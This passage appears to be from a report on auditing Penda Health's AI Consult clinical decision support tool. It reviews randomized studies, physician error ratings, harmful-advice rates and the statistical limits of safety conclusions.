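Penda did include hidden alerts when it introduced the second version of AI Consult in early 2025. This version runs automatically when a clinician finishes a section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model, GPT-4o, returns a colour, a rationale for the colour and an action to consider. Green means no concern, yellow means moderate concern, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", which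 logged the same output without displaying it.

Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. (Their abstract gives a total of 39,849, but the two groups sum to 39,579.) Penda's managers tracked the proportion of visits in which the last colour for at least one part of the notes was red. The proportion was initially 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians often missed or disregarded the alerts. After Penda fixed slow responses, coached staff and told clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, the proportion fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it.

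The colour is still only the model's rating, and a clinician might be able to clear a red alert by rewording the notes without treating the patient differently. The study therefore also had a panel of 108 physicians rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found an error for each final colour.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
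|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours carry information, but the physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits that ended on green. An auditor who read only the red alerts would miss those visits.

In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Random assignment and blind rating make this much stronger evidence than a comparison of alerts. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement on treatment was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write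 longer ones. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore have been an improvement in the notes. OpenAI, which makes the model, also funded the study and selected the physicians.

A hospital might prefer to use a language model as the rater because it could cover every visit. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate visits, it agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another, but its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (22%) than the physicians' did. The researchers suggest that the effect may be larger because clinicians had already adjusted their notes to suit a language model. The hospital should at least have clinicians rate a random sample of the same visits.

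Patients' own reports were weak evidence of the quality of care. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. Patients were also less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). An auditor who took staying with Penda as a sign of good treatment would therefore have counted some inappropriate prescriptions as good.

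### Harmful advice in the first version

In the 2024 review by Agweyu and colleagues, physicians checked 1,469 consultations with the first version of AI Consult for harmful advice. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, even though 99% of all responses agreed with local guidelines. They also had the clinician's notes from before and after the advice, and in 67 of the 115 cases the final notes included at least part of the harmful recommendation. Follow-up found no patient harmed by these recommendations.

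An earlier audit by Penda's own staff sampled 100 cases at random and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with enough documentation to analyse. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by that audit's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about one in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The internal reviewers may have been more lenient, or the cases may have differed. If the internal reviewers counted only what the later panel called major safety concerns (2.5% of responses), the chance of finding none rises to about 8%. Hospitals should write down what counts as an error before the review starts and include some outside reviewers.

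### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the second version improved patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, the non-physician clinicians who provide most of Penda's care, to work with or without the system. The model's output had to follow a JSON schema, and Penda kept the prompt under version control. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

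Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is possible because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. For example, one clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but could easily miss a smaller benefit.

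Physicians were more likely to give high ratings to the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes when the clinician had the tool. A hospital that audited only its notes might therefore expect patients' health to improve too, which this trial couldn't confirm.

Physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This review measured how often red alerts gave bad advice, but not how often the tool failed to show red when it should have. Checking records against each other also mattered in the trial. The researchers couldn't match 13 consultations to a medical record, and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who weren't supposed to have it, which led to 45 protocol violations.

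The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Even if the reviewers recognised every case, the sampling formula shows that with no such harm among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the trial can't rule out roughly 250 serious harms a year from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading the result as proof of safety, and cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.
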